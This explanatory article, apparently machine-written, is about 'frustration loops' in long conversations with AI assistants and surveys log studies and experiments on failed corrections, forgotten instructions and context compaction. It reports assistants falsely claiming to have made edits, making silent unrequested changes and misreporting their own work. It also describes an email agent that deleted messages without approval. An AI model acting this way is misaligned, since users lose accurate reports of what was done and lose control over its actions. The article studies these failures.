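# Frustration loops in long conversations with AI assistants

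## What a frustration loop is

A frustration loop is a series of exchanges in which an AI assistant fails, the person corrects it, the correction fails, and each round makes the next one harder. It can happen with any conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and can begin with a minor problem.

An invented session shows the pattern. In turn 1, a user pastes in her six-section report and asks an assistant to tighten the prose and use British spelling, but to leave section 3 unchanged because a lawyer has approved the wording. The assistant makes the changes she asked for but also rewrites section 3. In turn 2, she points this out and asks for the original section back. The assistant apologises and says it has restored section 3, but the report it returns still contains the rewritten version.

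In turn 3 she writes that section 3 is still wrong. The assistant apologises at greater length and says it has restored the original, but it has restored only about half. It has also changed "organisation" to "organization" in section 5 without mentioning it. In turn 4 she types "JUST PUT IT BACK". The assistant restores the whole report as she first pasted it, which fixes section 3 but removes every edit she wanted.

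In turn 1, the assistant ignored an instruction by rewriting section 3. In turn 2, it falsely reported an edit, an error some researchers call a confabulated edit. The spelling change in turn 3 is silent damage, an unrequested change that the assistant does not mention.

### What the model reads before each reply

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, so the example has four turns. A session is one continuous conversation. The context is the text that the assistant's language model receives as input for each reply, and it normally includes all the earlier turns.

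A language model keeps no memory between replies. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the software around the model has to resend the earlier messages every time. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* describes the same cycle, in which the input to each turn is the whole previous history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. By turn 4 of the example, the input therefore contains one correct copy of section 3, three wrong ones, two apologies and two statements that the section is back to normal.

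Some chat products, however, drop the oldest messages when space runs out, and some replace the early turns with a summary. Neither is likely to matter in a four-turn session, since recent models can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, so a late failure may result partly from the amount of text before it and not from the earlier failures in that text.

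### What frustration means

Psychologists have used the word "frustration" for two different things. A theory published by a group at Yale in 1939 defined frustration as an event, the blocking of a goal, and linked it to aggression. Leonard Berkowitz's *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989) shifted the emphasis to the bad feeling that the event causes. Most current work follows Berkowitz. In *Negative emotionality and behavioral inhibition are associated with subjective frustration*, Yazdi, Celorio-Mancera and Lundström (2026) defined frustration for their participants as a negative emotional response in someone who cannot reach a desired goal.

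Frustration also depends on expectation. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of research, defines frustration by the *unexpected* loss, reduction or delay of a reward, and separates it from not getting something one never expected. The user in the example expected section 3 to remain. After turn 2 she also expected the repair to be real, because the assistant had said so.

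Frustration also depends on when the obstacle appears. In *Escalating frustration*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 people work through up to four short tasks to win a coin, and blocked them at different points. People reported more frustration when they were blocked closer to the prize and when they had already put in more effort. By turn 3 the user's report is nearly finished and she has checked section 3 twice, so on this evidence the same slip should bother her more than it did in turn 1.

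*Frustration* (Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2023) draws on an older model of frustration with computers in which the immediate response is adaptive because it shifts attention from the task to the obstacle, so that the person can deal with it. Turn 2 is an example of this response. But escalation into anger or helplessness makes the problem harder to solve. *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis* (1941), by Miller, Sears and colleagues in the Yale group, describes one way this escalation can happen. It proposes that frustration prompts several kinds of response, including aggression, and that aggression becomes more likely to dominate as the others fail and weaken. It adds that not enough was known at the time to say whether this must happen.

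Repeated frustration seems to be normal with computers generally. Hertzum and Hornbæk asked 234 people to log every frustrating episode in an hour of ordinary computer use. They said that 84% of the episodes had happened before and that they could not resolve 26%.

The frustration in a "frustration loop" is the user's. Language models can also produce text that reads as frustrated, but that is a separate phenomenon. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional instability in language models, found that the frustration in a model's replies increased as it received repeated negative feedback. The increase was much smaller when the experimenters hid the model's own earlier replies from it.

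### What counts as a loop

A frustration loop needs a failure, a correction that also fails, and some way in which each round makes the next harder. A correction is a user message saying that the last reply was wrong or ignored a request. Studies of conversation logs often count pushback, a broader category that includes any correction, rejection or report of failure.

The nearest published match to a frustration loop is the "death spiral", one of eight labels for failed conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). In a death spiral, the user keeps asking or correcting, and the assistant keeps producing much the same output. The label requires that nothing improves but not that anything gets worse, so some death spirals will be simple stalls.

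Turn 1 of the example is a single failure. If the assistant had really restored section 3 in turn 2, the session would have contained a failure and a repair, but no loop. A long session with many corrections may also be healthy, provided that each correction works and the next one concerns something new. Telling these cases apart requires reading the whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding assistants, does this because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3.

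Anger alone is poor evidence of a loop. A user may type in capitals from the first message because of a deadline or a grievance from an earlier session. In a loop, the user's tone changes after a correction has failed.

The hardest distinction is between failures that compound and failures that only accumulate. Failures compound when, with the task held constant, one makes the next more likely or worse. If they add up without this effect, they only accumulate.

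### The arithmetic of three failures in a row

Suppose an assistant fails on one turn in five, regardless of how earlier turns went. The chance that the first three turns all fail is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one session in 125. Now suppose each failure raises the chance of failure on the next turn to 0.5, and a success returns it to 0.2. The chance that the first three turns all fail becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one session in 20.

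Compounding is hard to detect from the average failure rate, which it raises only from 20% of turns to about 29% over a long session. It has a much larger effect on runs of failures. In a session of twenty turns, the chance of at least one run of three failures is about 11% without compounding and about 54% with it. A single run of three still proves very little, since it can happen by chance. Stronger evidence would be a higher failure rate after failures than after successes.

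Even that comparison is reliable only if every turn is equally hard. Real turns vary in difficulty, and hard tasks cause both failed replies and long conversations (the difficulty effect).

Failures can also compound by taking more of the user's time, even if they don't become more likely. After the false report in turn 2, the user can no longer take the assistant's word for anything, so she has to compare the whole text after every reply. A failure in turn 3 may take her twenty minutes to deal with, while the one in turn 1 took two.

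### The argument for compounding

The claim that failures compound rests on three premises.

1. A failure in the context makes the model's next failure more likely.
2. A failed correction changes what the user feels and writes.
3. The changed messages get worse answers.

Early evidence for the premise about the context comes from experiments without frustrated users. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models err more after seeing their own past errors, even after accounting for the effect of a long context. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than three-quarters of wrong multiple-choice answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models recovered once they had correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong, but others stayed badly impaired. The premise about the user belongs to psychology and to research on customer service, where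 a failure followed by a failed repair is called a double deviation. Experimenters can test whether the user's changed messages get worse answers from models by sending the same request in different tones.

Each premise can be true without the others. A coding assistant that works alone for an hour may carry its early mistakes into later work, regardless of how the user feels. A user may grow curt and angry even though the model answers curt, angry messages as well as polite ones. Or a model may answer such messages badly even though people rarely write them after a failed correction.

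They do not carry equal weight in the argument either. If failures in the context breed failures, that is enough by itself to raise the chance of the next one. The premises about the user's feelings and about the answers to changed messages can raise it only together, because a change in the user does nothing to the model unless it reaches the model through the text. And the change might well be for the better. Someone whose correction has just failed may write a more careful one, pasting in the original section 3 and asking for that text word for word. In that case the failed correction has changed her message and improved her chances, and the user is what breaks the loop. (The cost of a failure is less demanding. It can rise as soon as she stops trusting the replies, whatever she writes.)

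### Three hard cases

Some people correct the assistant on nearly every turn and are content. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied about 21,000 public ChatGPT conversations and found at least one failure in 64% of those with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. Most of the skilled users' failures were visible because the users objected to them. These users also brought harder tasks, and greater skill was associated with more success after controlling for complexity and length. Measuring loops by counting corrections would rank these conversations among the worst.

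The expert is not in a loop if her corrections work, but she is in one if the same correction fails three times, even if she is in a good mood. Her goal is then blocked, which is frustration in the 1939 sense, and the wrong drafts are piling up in the context. Her good mood does remove one way the loop can get worse. If she expects to need five drafts, a poor second draft doesn't deprive her of anything she expected, so she has little to be frustrated about by Green and colleagues' definition, and less reason to start writing worse messages.

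A user who closes the window after turn 1 and repairs section 3 by hand is not in a frustration loop. The assistant has failed and she may be thoroughly annoyed, but she never corrected it. This is probably more common than a loop. Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 conversations for *Invisible Failures*, and the user gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of those that failed. The failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. A language model labelled the conversations, and Potts and Sudhof concede that a silent departure is the hardest pattern to identify. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* leaves out such cases, including developers who quietly fix the code themselves.

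A user's silence is also weak evidence that they are calm. When Eben and colleagues blocked people from winning a prize, those people reported frustration afterwards, but their frowning and smiling muscles were as active after losses as after wins. Frustration also doesn't always drive people away. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier research in which frustration passed sooner than boredom and did less damage to learning. The loops in logs therefore come from people who stayed to argue, and these people may differ from those who left.

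A request that the assistant cannot meet is the most awkward case. Suppose the user wants a report cut to 800 words with section 3 untouched, but section 3 alone runs to 900. Every reply will fail, however the user corrects it, and Green and colleagues describe unsolvable tasks as a reliable way to frustrate people. In a log this would look just like a loop. But the chance of failure was already 1 in the first turn, so no failure can make the next more likely. Only the burden on the user can compound, and it will if the assistant keeps claiming to have met both demands, because she has to recount the words each time. An assistant that points out the conflict in turn 1 spares her these repeated failures and checks, though she still has to give up one of her demands.

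## What conversation logs show about repeated failure

Logs of real conversations show how often people correct an assistant and, sometimes, whether the correction worked. They can't show what would have happened if the earlier reply had been right, and the argument that failures compound depends on that comparison. They also leave out failures that users never mention.

Four studies come closest to the question. Two cover coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. A third looks at people asking older chatbots for help with code, and the smallest follows students who used ChatGPT for coursework and everyday questions.

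### How often people object

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. The September 2026 release contains about 229,000 user messages. A language model used the preceding conversation to classify each message as correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or carrying on. Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns, or 50.2% when interruptions while the agent was working are included. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

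The label is too broad for a rate that high to show that loops are widespread. It covers users who change their requirements partway through, so a developer who sees a working feature and decides against it counts as correcting the agent. The labelling is also rough. On 100 messages that people had labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 79 times on whether the message was pushback at all. Baumann and colleagues caution against taking such labels at face value.

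*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports a far lower figure using some of the same data. It combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's first release with 14,789 that developers had exported using a different tool. It counts episodes, defined as breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to, with quotations from the session as evidence. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half, leaving 16,118. Episodes were often removed because the developer had never complained or because the log wasn't enough to establish what the agent had done. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

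In command-line sessions, more than two-thirds of which came from SWE-chat, the stricter method found 0.051 episodes of breakdown per turn, or about one in twenty. The other method found pushback in nearly every second turn. Much of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. Four angry messages about one bug are four cases of pushback but may be a single episode, and a user's change of mind counts as pushback but not as an episode. The stricter method will also have discarded some real failures. Neither number is a count of loops, because that would require knowing whether each correction worked.

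### What people object to

The most common complaint in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is that the agent broke an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. The agent misread the user's intentions in 26.95% of episodes, reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58%, and wrote faulty code in 17.82%. (An episode can have more than one label.) More than a quarter of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint, usually because the agent said it had met a condition when it hadn't.

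Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. Agents did not necessarily break constraints more often, because a category's share also rises when it declines more slowly than the total.

The evidence is stronger for the increase in broken constraints than for the increase in inaccurate reports. The share of broken constraints rose by a statistically significant amount both in code editors and at the command line. The share of inaccurate reports also rose in both settings, but neither increase was statistically significant. Its overall rise may therefore partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports are more common.

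The change in the mix of episode types still matters for loops. A malformed command usually produces an error message that the agent can read. Where the log shows a repair, agents had fixed about a fifth of these errors unprompted, compared with 3% across all types of episode. A broken constraint often produces no error message, so the agent depends on the user to notice it and complain.

### How troubled sessions end

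Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) have a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 5.52% the developer took over.

Both figures are easy to read too much into. An episode without a visible resolution may still have ended well, since a developer whose problem has gone away tends to move on to the next request without saying so. The share that needed pushback is high partly because an episode enters the data only if the developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent caught and fixed before anyone complained. The 1,504 cases do show that corrections often work. Each of those that ended with a repair after pushback is a failure followed by a successful correction, even if some took several attempts.

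The session ratings in SWE-chat also suggest that much of the pushback comes from sessions that made progress, as it did with the skilled ChatGPT users who objected often and still did well. A language model scored every session from 0 to 100 for overall success, and 87.5% scored at least 50. But 50 is a lenient threshold. The scoring instructions give 50 to 69 to sessions with a significant part unfinished or a known defect, and they allow for a user who had to correct the agent repeatedly about one thing. A session could therefore contain a frustration loop and still score at least 50.

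Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions with the lowest scores. Most often, either the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request. Loops also occurred, but they weren't typical. In one session that scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections and never checked its assumption.

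These loops may be under-represented, though, because the recording tool publishes a session only when the developer saves the resulting code to the project. A loop can naturally end with the developer giving up after several failed corrections and discarding the code, which leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

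Recovery looks much worse in older data. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 378 coding conversations, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024, from two public collections. A language model estimated the user's satisfaction with each reply on a five-point scale, and people checked a fifth of the ratings. Satisfaction rarely began low and ended high in any kind of conversation. Among conversations in which users kept returning to the same starting point, 30.5% ended with two unsatisfactory turns in a row. Typically the user had reworded the request, received another poor answer and left.

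That is close to a loop, and it may have been common at the time. But these models failed to follow 51.76% of their instructions. At that rate, more than a quarter of two-turn conversations would contain two failures by chance. The study is useful as history, but it provides little evidence of how well a current agent recovers.

### Where failures cluster

If failures compound, trouble should come in clusters, and several of the studies find clusters of some kind.

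*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) has the best measure of failure because it uses users' own reports. Over two weeks, 25 students submitted 194 ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension, along with what they had wanted, how the conversation had gone and a satisfaction rating. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one. Of the conversations with at least one follow-up message, 30.0% failed, compared with 12.0% of single-turn conversations. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages and successful ones 3.12.

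The sample is small, with only about nine failures among the single-turn conversations. The students also chose which conversations to submit, with instructions to pick ones worth reflecting on, so the rates describe memorable conversations more than typical ones. In ten of the 194 conversations, repeated attempts never produced a usable result. This category resembles a loop, and it had the lowest average satisfaction of any group.

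Ojewale and colleagues interpret a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, and the differences between tasks mostly fit this. Students sent follow-ups in 80.0% of coding conversations, and 32.0% of those conversations failed. For brainstorming, the figures were 30.8% and 15.4%. Requests for plans and advice are an exception. Students sent follow-ups in 69.2% of these conversations, but only 11.5% failed. Planning a trip takes some back and forth even when every answer is good.

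Trouble also persists from one session to the next. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the chance that a session contained an episode was 0.519 if the previous session on the same project had contained one, and 0.336 if it hadn't. This is weak evidence that trouble compounds through the context, since a new session normally starts without the old conversation. Faulty code left from the first session or a developer who is still annoyed could cause trouble in the second.

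Repeated failure also has more mundane explanations. Malformed commands were the most persistent type of failure, recurring about four times as often as chance would predict. In one case, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows shell didn't accept. An agent with the same habit will fail the same way tomorrow, because the developer will be using the same shell. Longer sessions are also more likely to include an episode. At one episode per ten turns, a three-turn session has a 27% chance of containing at least one, while a twenty-turn session has an 88% chance. A developer who usually works in long sessions will therefore have many troubled ones in a row.

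Failures also cluster late in the conversation in the older chatbot data. In conversations of more than four turns, 27.34% of the non-compliant replies came in the last fifth and 16.48% in the first. Some of this difference may result from how the conversations were divided into fifths. If a turn's position is its number divided by the length of the conversation, a six-turn conversation has two turns in the last fifth and one in each of the others. In those conversations, a model with a constant failure rate would have a third of its failures in the last fifth.

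Longer conversations were also more often about fixing bugs, which was the main task in 11.5% to 15.1% of conversations with two to four turns and 71.4% of those with fourteen. The models failed 61.84% of requests to fix bugs and 45.61% of requests for information, so longer conversations contained more of the work that the models did badly. Poor early answers may have drawn people into cycles of revision, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the numbers would be similar if people with hard-to-fix bugs simply stayed longer.

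One result from the same data is closer to a direct test of compounding. When users questioned the model's previous answer, the next reply failed 70.73% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of request. Compounding would produce this pattern, but the rate is based on 41 messages, and people presumably question answers most on tasks a model can't do.

### The difficulty effect

The difficulty effect, in which hard tasks produce both the failures and the long conversations, may confound all of these results. A small calculation shows how closely this effect can resemble compounding.

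Suppose that 80% of tasks are easy and an assistant fails on them with probability 0.1 per turn. The other 20% are hard, and it fails on those with probability 0.6. Within any one task the probability never changes, so there is no compounding at all. The average failure rate is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2,

which is the same one turn in five as in the earlier arithmetic. But the chance that the first three turns all fail is now

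0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0008 + 0.0432 = 0.044.

That is more than five times the 0.008 for an assistant that fails on a fifth of turns whatever the task, and nearly as high as the 0.05 for one whose failures compound. Failure is also more likely after a failure than after a success. The chance that two given turns in a row both fail is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.08. Dividing this by the average failure rate of 0.2 gives a 0.4 chance of failure after a failure, compared with 0.15 after a success.

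| | Same risk on every turn | Each failure raises the risk | Mix of easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three turns all fail | 0.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Failure after a failure | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Failure after a success | 20% | 20% | 15% |

In the mixed case, a failure has no effect on the next turn, but it is evidence that the task was hard to begin with. The chance of a hard task is 20% before the first turn, 60% after one failure, and 90% after two.

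The apparent effect of conversation length is just as misleading. Suppose each user stops as soon as a reply is right. Then 80% of conversations end after one turn. Hard tasks make up 10% of those conversations but 60% of the ones that continue to a second turn. The failure rate is 20% on the first turn, 40% on the second, 55% on the third and 59% on the fourth. A plot of failure rate against turn number would suggest a steep decline in quality, although the failure rate within every conversation is constant.

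Sorting the tasks by difficulty would remove the illusion. Among the hard tasks, the assistant fails 60% of the time after a failure and 60% after a success. But real logs have no difficulty labels, and using the number of failures as the label would be circular. Sorting by topic helps a little. In SWE-chat, the pushback rate reached 74% for user-interface work, well above the overall average, so tasks clearly differ a lot. But user-interface work still includes both easy and hard jobs.

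### What logs can settle and what needs an experiment

Economists have faced the same problem with employment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. Working might itself have changed their prospects, for example by raising their wages. Heckman calls this true state dependence. Or the women might have differed all along in ways nobody had measured, in which case the dependence is spurious.

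Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means the event happens. In one version, each person has an urn with a different mix and puts every ball back after drawing it. This corresponds to the easy and hard tasks. In another version, all the urns start the same, but each red ball drawn adds more red balls to that person's urn, which corresponds to compounding. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a record of each person over time, to compare that person's earlier and later results.

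Both explanations can be true at once. Heckman found that past employment affected later employment among married women past their childbearing years, but methods that accounted poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated this effect. Similarly, failures may compound even if the difficulty effect is real, but the raw pattern in a log can't establish that they do, or by how much.

The equivalent for conversations would be to check whether the assistant fails more often after its failures than after its successes in the same session. None of the four studies reports this comparison. It would need long sessions, but the median session in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has three user messages in a code editor and five at the command line.

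Even with long sessions, harder work could look like compounding failures when a session is compared with itself. In another version of Heckman's urn model, the contents of each urn change at random, regardless of what the person draws. Similarly, a developer who moves from an easy part of a project to a hard one and stays there for ten turns will see failures bunch together in those turns, even if earlier failures did not make later ones more likely.

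Researchers can use logs to measure how often people object, what they object to and which kinds of work go worst. Logs also contain real examples of loops, like the session with the animation setting. They could also provide evidence against compounding. If assistants failed no more often after a failure than after a success, the compounding effect would have to be small or offset by something else, such as clearer messages from users.

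To find out whether one failure causes another, an experimenter has to hold the task constant and change only what came before. Replaying a recorded session with a better agent doesn't do this because, as *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains, each message in the recording responds to what the original agent did. If the user complained that the agent saved a change too early, and the new agent doesn't save it early, the recorded complaint no longer makes sense.

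Their solution is a user simulator, a program that plays the user. It works from a model of what the person in the recording wanted, what satisfied them and what prompted each request. They replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. Their score measured how much of the work the agent completed, with a penalty for needing more messages from the user. The version that avoided the mistakes scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23.

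This comparison holds the task constant, but it can't isolate compounding. An agent that avoids a mistake saves the user a correction even if the mistake wouldn't have affected later turns, so accumulation alone could explain the better score. Kim and colleagues also designed the comparison to test their simulator, and the difference between the two agents wasn't statistically significant with three other simulators. To test compounding, researchers would give a model the same request with and without failed attempts in the context, and compare only the replies that follow.

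## Ignored and forgotten instructions

In the coding logs, users complained most often that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. A user who says "it ignored me" may be describing any of four failures, and a correction that fixes one may not help with another.

The assistant may never have followed the instruction. In the example session, the user asked it to leave section 3 unchanged, but its first reply rewrote that section. Or it may have followed the instruction at first and later dropped it, as when it used British spelling in turn 1 but changed "organisation" to "organization" in turn 3.

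A habit from training or a higher-priority instruction may also have overridden the request. If the user had asked in turn 2 for the text alone, with no apology, the assistant might still have apologised in turn 3 because training had made that its usual response to a complaint, or because the company that runs it had told it to in a message she can't see. Finally, the assistant may have read the instruction differently. The user meant section 3 when she wrote "JUST PUT IT BACK", but the assistant put back the whole report.

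These descriptions can overlap. The American spelling in turn 3 is a dropped instruction, but it is also an override if the model uses American spelling by default. "Forgotten" is imprecise for both, since an instruction from turn 1 is normally still in the context in turn 30 unless the software has cut or summarised the early turns.

### The same rule in short and long conversations

The most direct way to test whether an instruction lasts is to give the same one in a short conversation and a long one. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) did this with a rule to answer in at most five sentences. In the single-turn version, the rule came in the same message as a question that invited a long answer. In the multi-turn version, the user stated the rule, talked about unrelated topics for several turns and then asked such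 a question. Across nine models and 900 pairs of conversations, models kept to the limit in 76.4% of single-turn conversations and 39.6% of multi-turn ones.

GPT-4o's rate of following the rule fell from 96% in a single turn to 63% in multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 96% to 89%. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but comparing single-turn and multi-turn results still separates two kinds of failure. GPT-4o-mini could follow the rule but often stopped doing so in longer conversations, whereas Ministral-8B followed it only 27% of the time even in a single turn. Myung found no steady decline with length, but the published breakdown covers only six lengths, up to eleven turns, and some conversations ran to fifteen.

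In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models kept following rules while a simulated user asked 50 everyday questions. They took the rules from real conversations and removed those that models tended to follow unprompted. With one rule, the share of replies that obeyed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. With three rules, the share that obeyed all of them fell by 38% when the rules were given together at the start and by 63% when they were given one at a time.

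The last figure exaggerates the problem, because those conversations begin with one rule to satisfy and end with three. But even with all three rules in place, the models did worse when the rules had arrived with five-turn gaps between them than when they had all arrived at the start. This matters for frustration loops because a user who keeps correcting an assistant is often adding instructions one at a time.

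Even Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models, declined by 40% when rules arrived gradually. Part of the decline may come from the models' own earlier replies, which stay in the context whether or not they followed the rules.

An assistant can also fail to follow an instruction within a single task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of which included a file with an instruction to begin every function with a short marker comment. Without the file, the agent wrote the marker in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied about 60% to 68% of the time, depending on how the file was arranged. The instruction was trivial, so difficulty can't explain the failures.

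Each additional function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. For an agent complying 70% of the time, compliance would drop by roughly one percentage point per function. McMillan noticed the trend only during the analysis, and the decline was uneven. When the agent built a dashboard, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% late in the session, but it stayed high in page and layout files. Something about the kind of code matters as well as the distance from the instruction.

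### Competition among instructions

An assistant may fail to follow some instructions when it is given many at once. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that met between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules concerned structure, such as the exact number of paragraphs, and the rest named words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, almost no essay from any model met them all.

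Some of that is expected, since more rules give more chances to break one. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all ten rules in 94% of essays, which implies about 99.4% per rule if the rules don't affect one another. The table compares its results with what that per-rule rate would predict.

| Rules at once | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays obeying every rule | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Predicted if rules did not interfere | 94% | 88% | 77% | 60% |

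The results fall far below the prediction, even though the added rules were easier on average than the five structural ones. So the experiment shows interference, but not its cause. An essay that must include some words and avoid dozens of others is harder to write, even for a model that keeps track of the whole list.

The user in the example gave only three instructions, so the assistant is unlikely to have rewritten section 3 because it had too many to follow. That explanation is more plausible in a product whose maker has added a long list of rules. With few instructions, a conflict between two of them is a more likely cause. The assistant may have applied "tighten the prose" to the whole report, despite the exception "leave section 3 unchanged".

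### Instructions far back in the context

A model produces each word by weighting the text before it. As the text grows, each instruction may receive a smaller share of the weight, which researchers call attention dilution. This is a reasonable explanation for lapses in long conversations, but the experiments here measure models' accuracy at different lengths and positions, not the weighting itself.

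Models from 2026 still perform worse with longer contexts, some much more than others. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with contexts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' combined scores over lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than their combined scores over lengths up to 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Finding particular items in the text was among the skills that declined most, with GPT-5.2's score falling from 88 to 47. When a context was too long for a model, the testers cut out its middle, so some of the loss reflects text that the model never received.

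Models do much better at ordinary lengths. In a second experiment, Eliav asked five models for facts from an invented encyclopedia, and all answered almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 85% and 97% at 256,000 tokens, depending on the formatting, and between 67% and 87% at 512,000.

The example session would normally be far shorter than that, so length alone probably doesn't explain its failures. But answering recall questions is an easier test than following standing instructions, because each question indicates what to look for. The model has to apply an instruction such as "use British spelling" in every reply without a reminder.

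Position can matter in much shorter contexts. Eliav cites work from 2023 in which models recalled material best from the start and end of the context and worst from the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that newer models similarly did worse on a maths problem in the middle of filler text than on one at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, so they could evidently solve it and were hindered by its position. *MGAL* (2026) found that models were better at filling in a missing sentence when the instruction was closer to the gap.

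McMillan, by contrast, moved the marker instruction from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom and found no detectable difference. These results are compatible because, wherever the instruction stood in that file, all the code the agent later read and wrote came after it.

### Instructions lost in a summary

Compaction is developers' term for replacing earlier turns with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the user may get no sign that anything has changed.

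Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an email agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions when the user sent a message such as "continue".

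The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). The difference is large, although the sessions amount to fewer than 100 independent trials because they came from 20 runs with five different follow-up messages each.

Wang and colleagues then tested several compaction methods, mostly with small open models, which kept an average of 17% of such rules. That figure is probably too low for ordinary use, because each chat history in the test joined about 128 separate conversations, giving a summariser some reason to treat a rule from the first one as no longer relevant. Still, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules from real coding tasks, where the rule and the work belonged together.

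Larger models do better but still lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of about 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The losses build up because each new summary draws on an earlier one that may already lack a rule. Across the models, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two.

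The same study examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of the user's constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to touch, such as "Leave section 3 unchanged". Salle and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to carry on, and an agent can carry on without a prohibition. An agent can also recover some requirements by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

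This kind of loss is at least fixable. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's rules into a separate list, which the software added to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules.

### A software fault that looked like forgetting

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes to the product, one of which removed part of the context.

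Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns so that later replies can draw on why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The bug left the user's instructions in place, but the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier choices. Anthropic writes that this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive".

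Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. It released a fix on 10 April. Users could not tell whether the bug was at fault or the model was bad at following instructions, so they could have reworded a clear request several times without fixing the problem.

The other two changes removed no context. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, but it reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones. On 16 April, it added hidden instructions limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew the limit four days later. The hidden limit would also have conflicted with a user's request for full explanations.

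### Defaults and rival instructions

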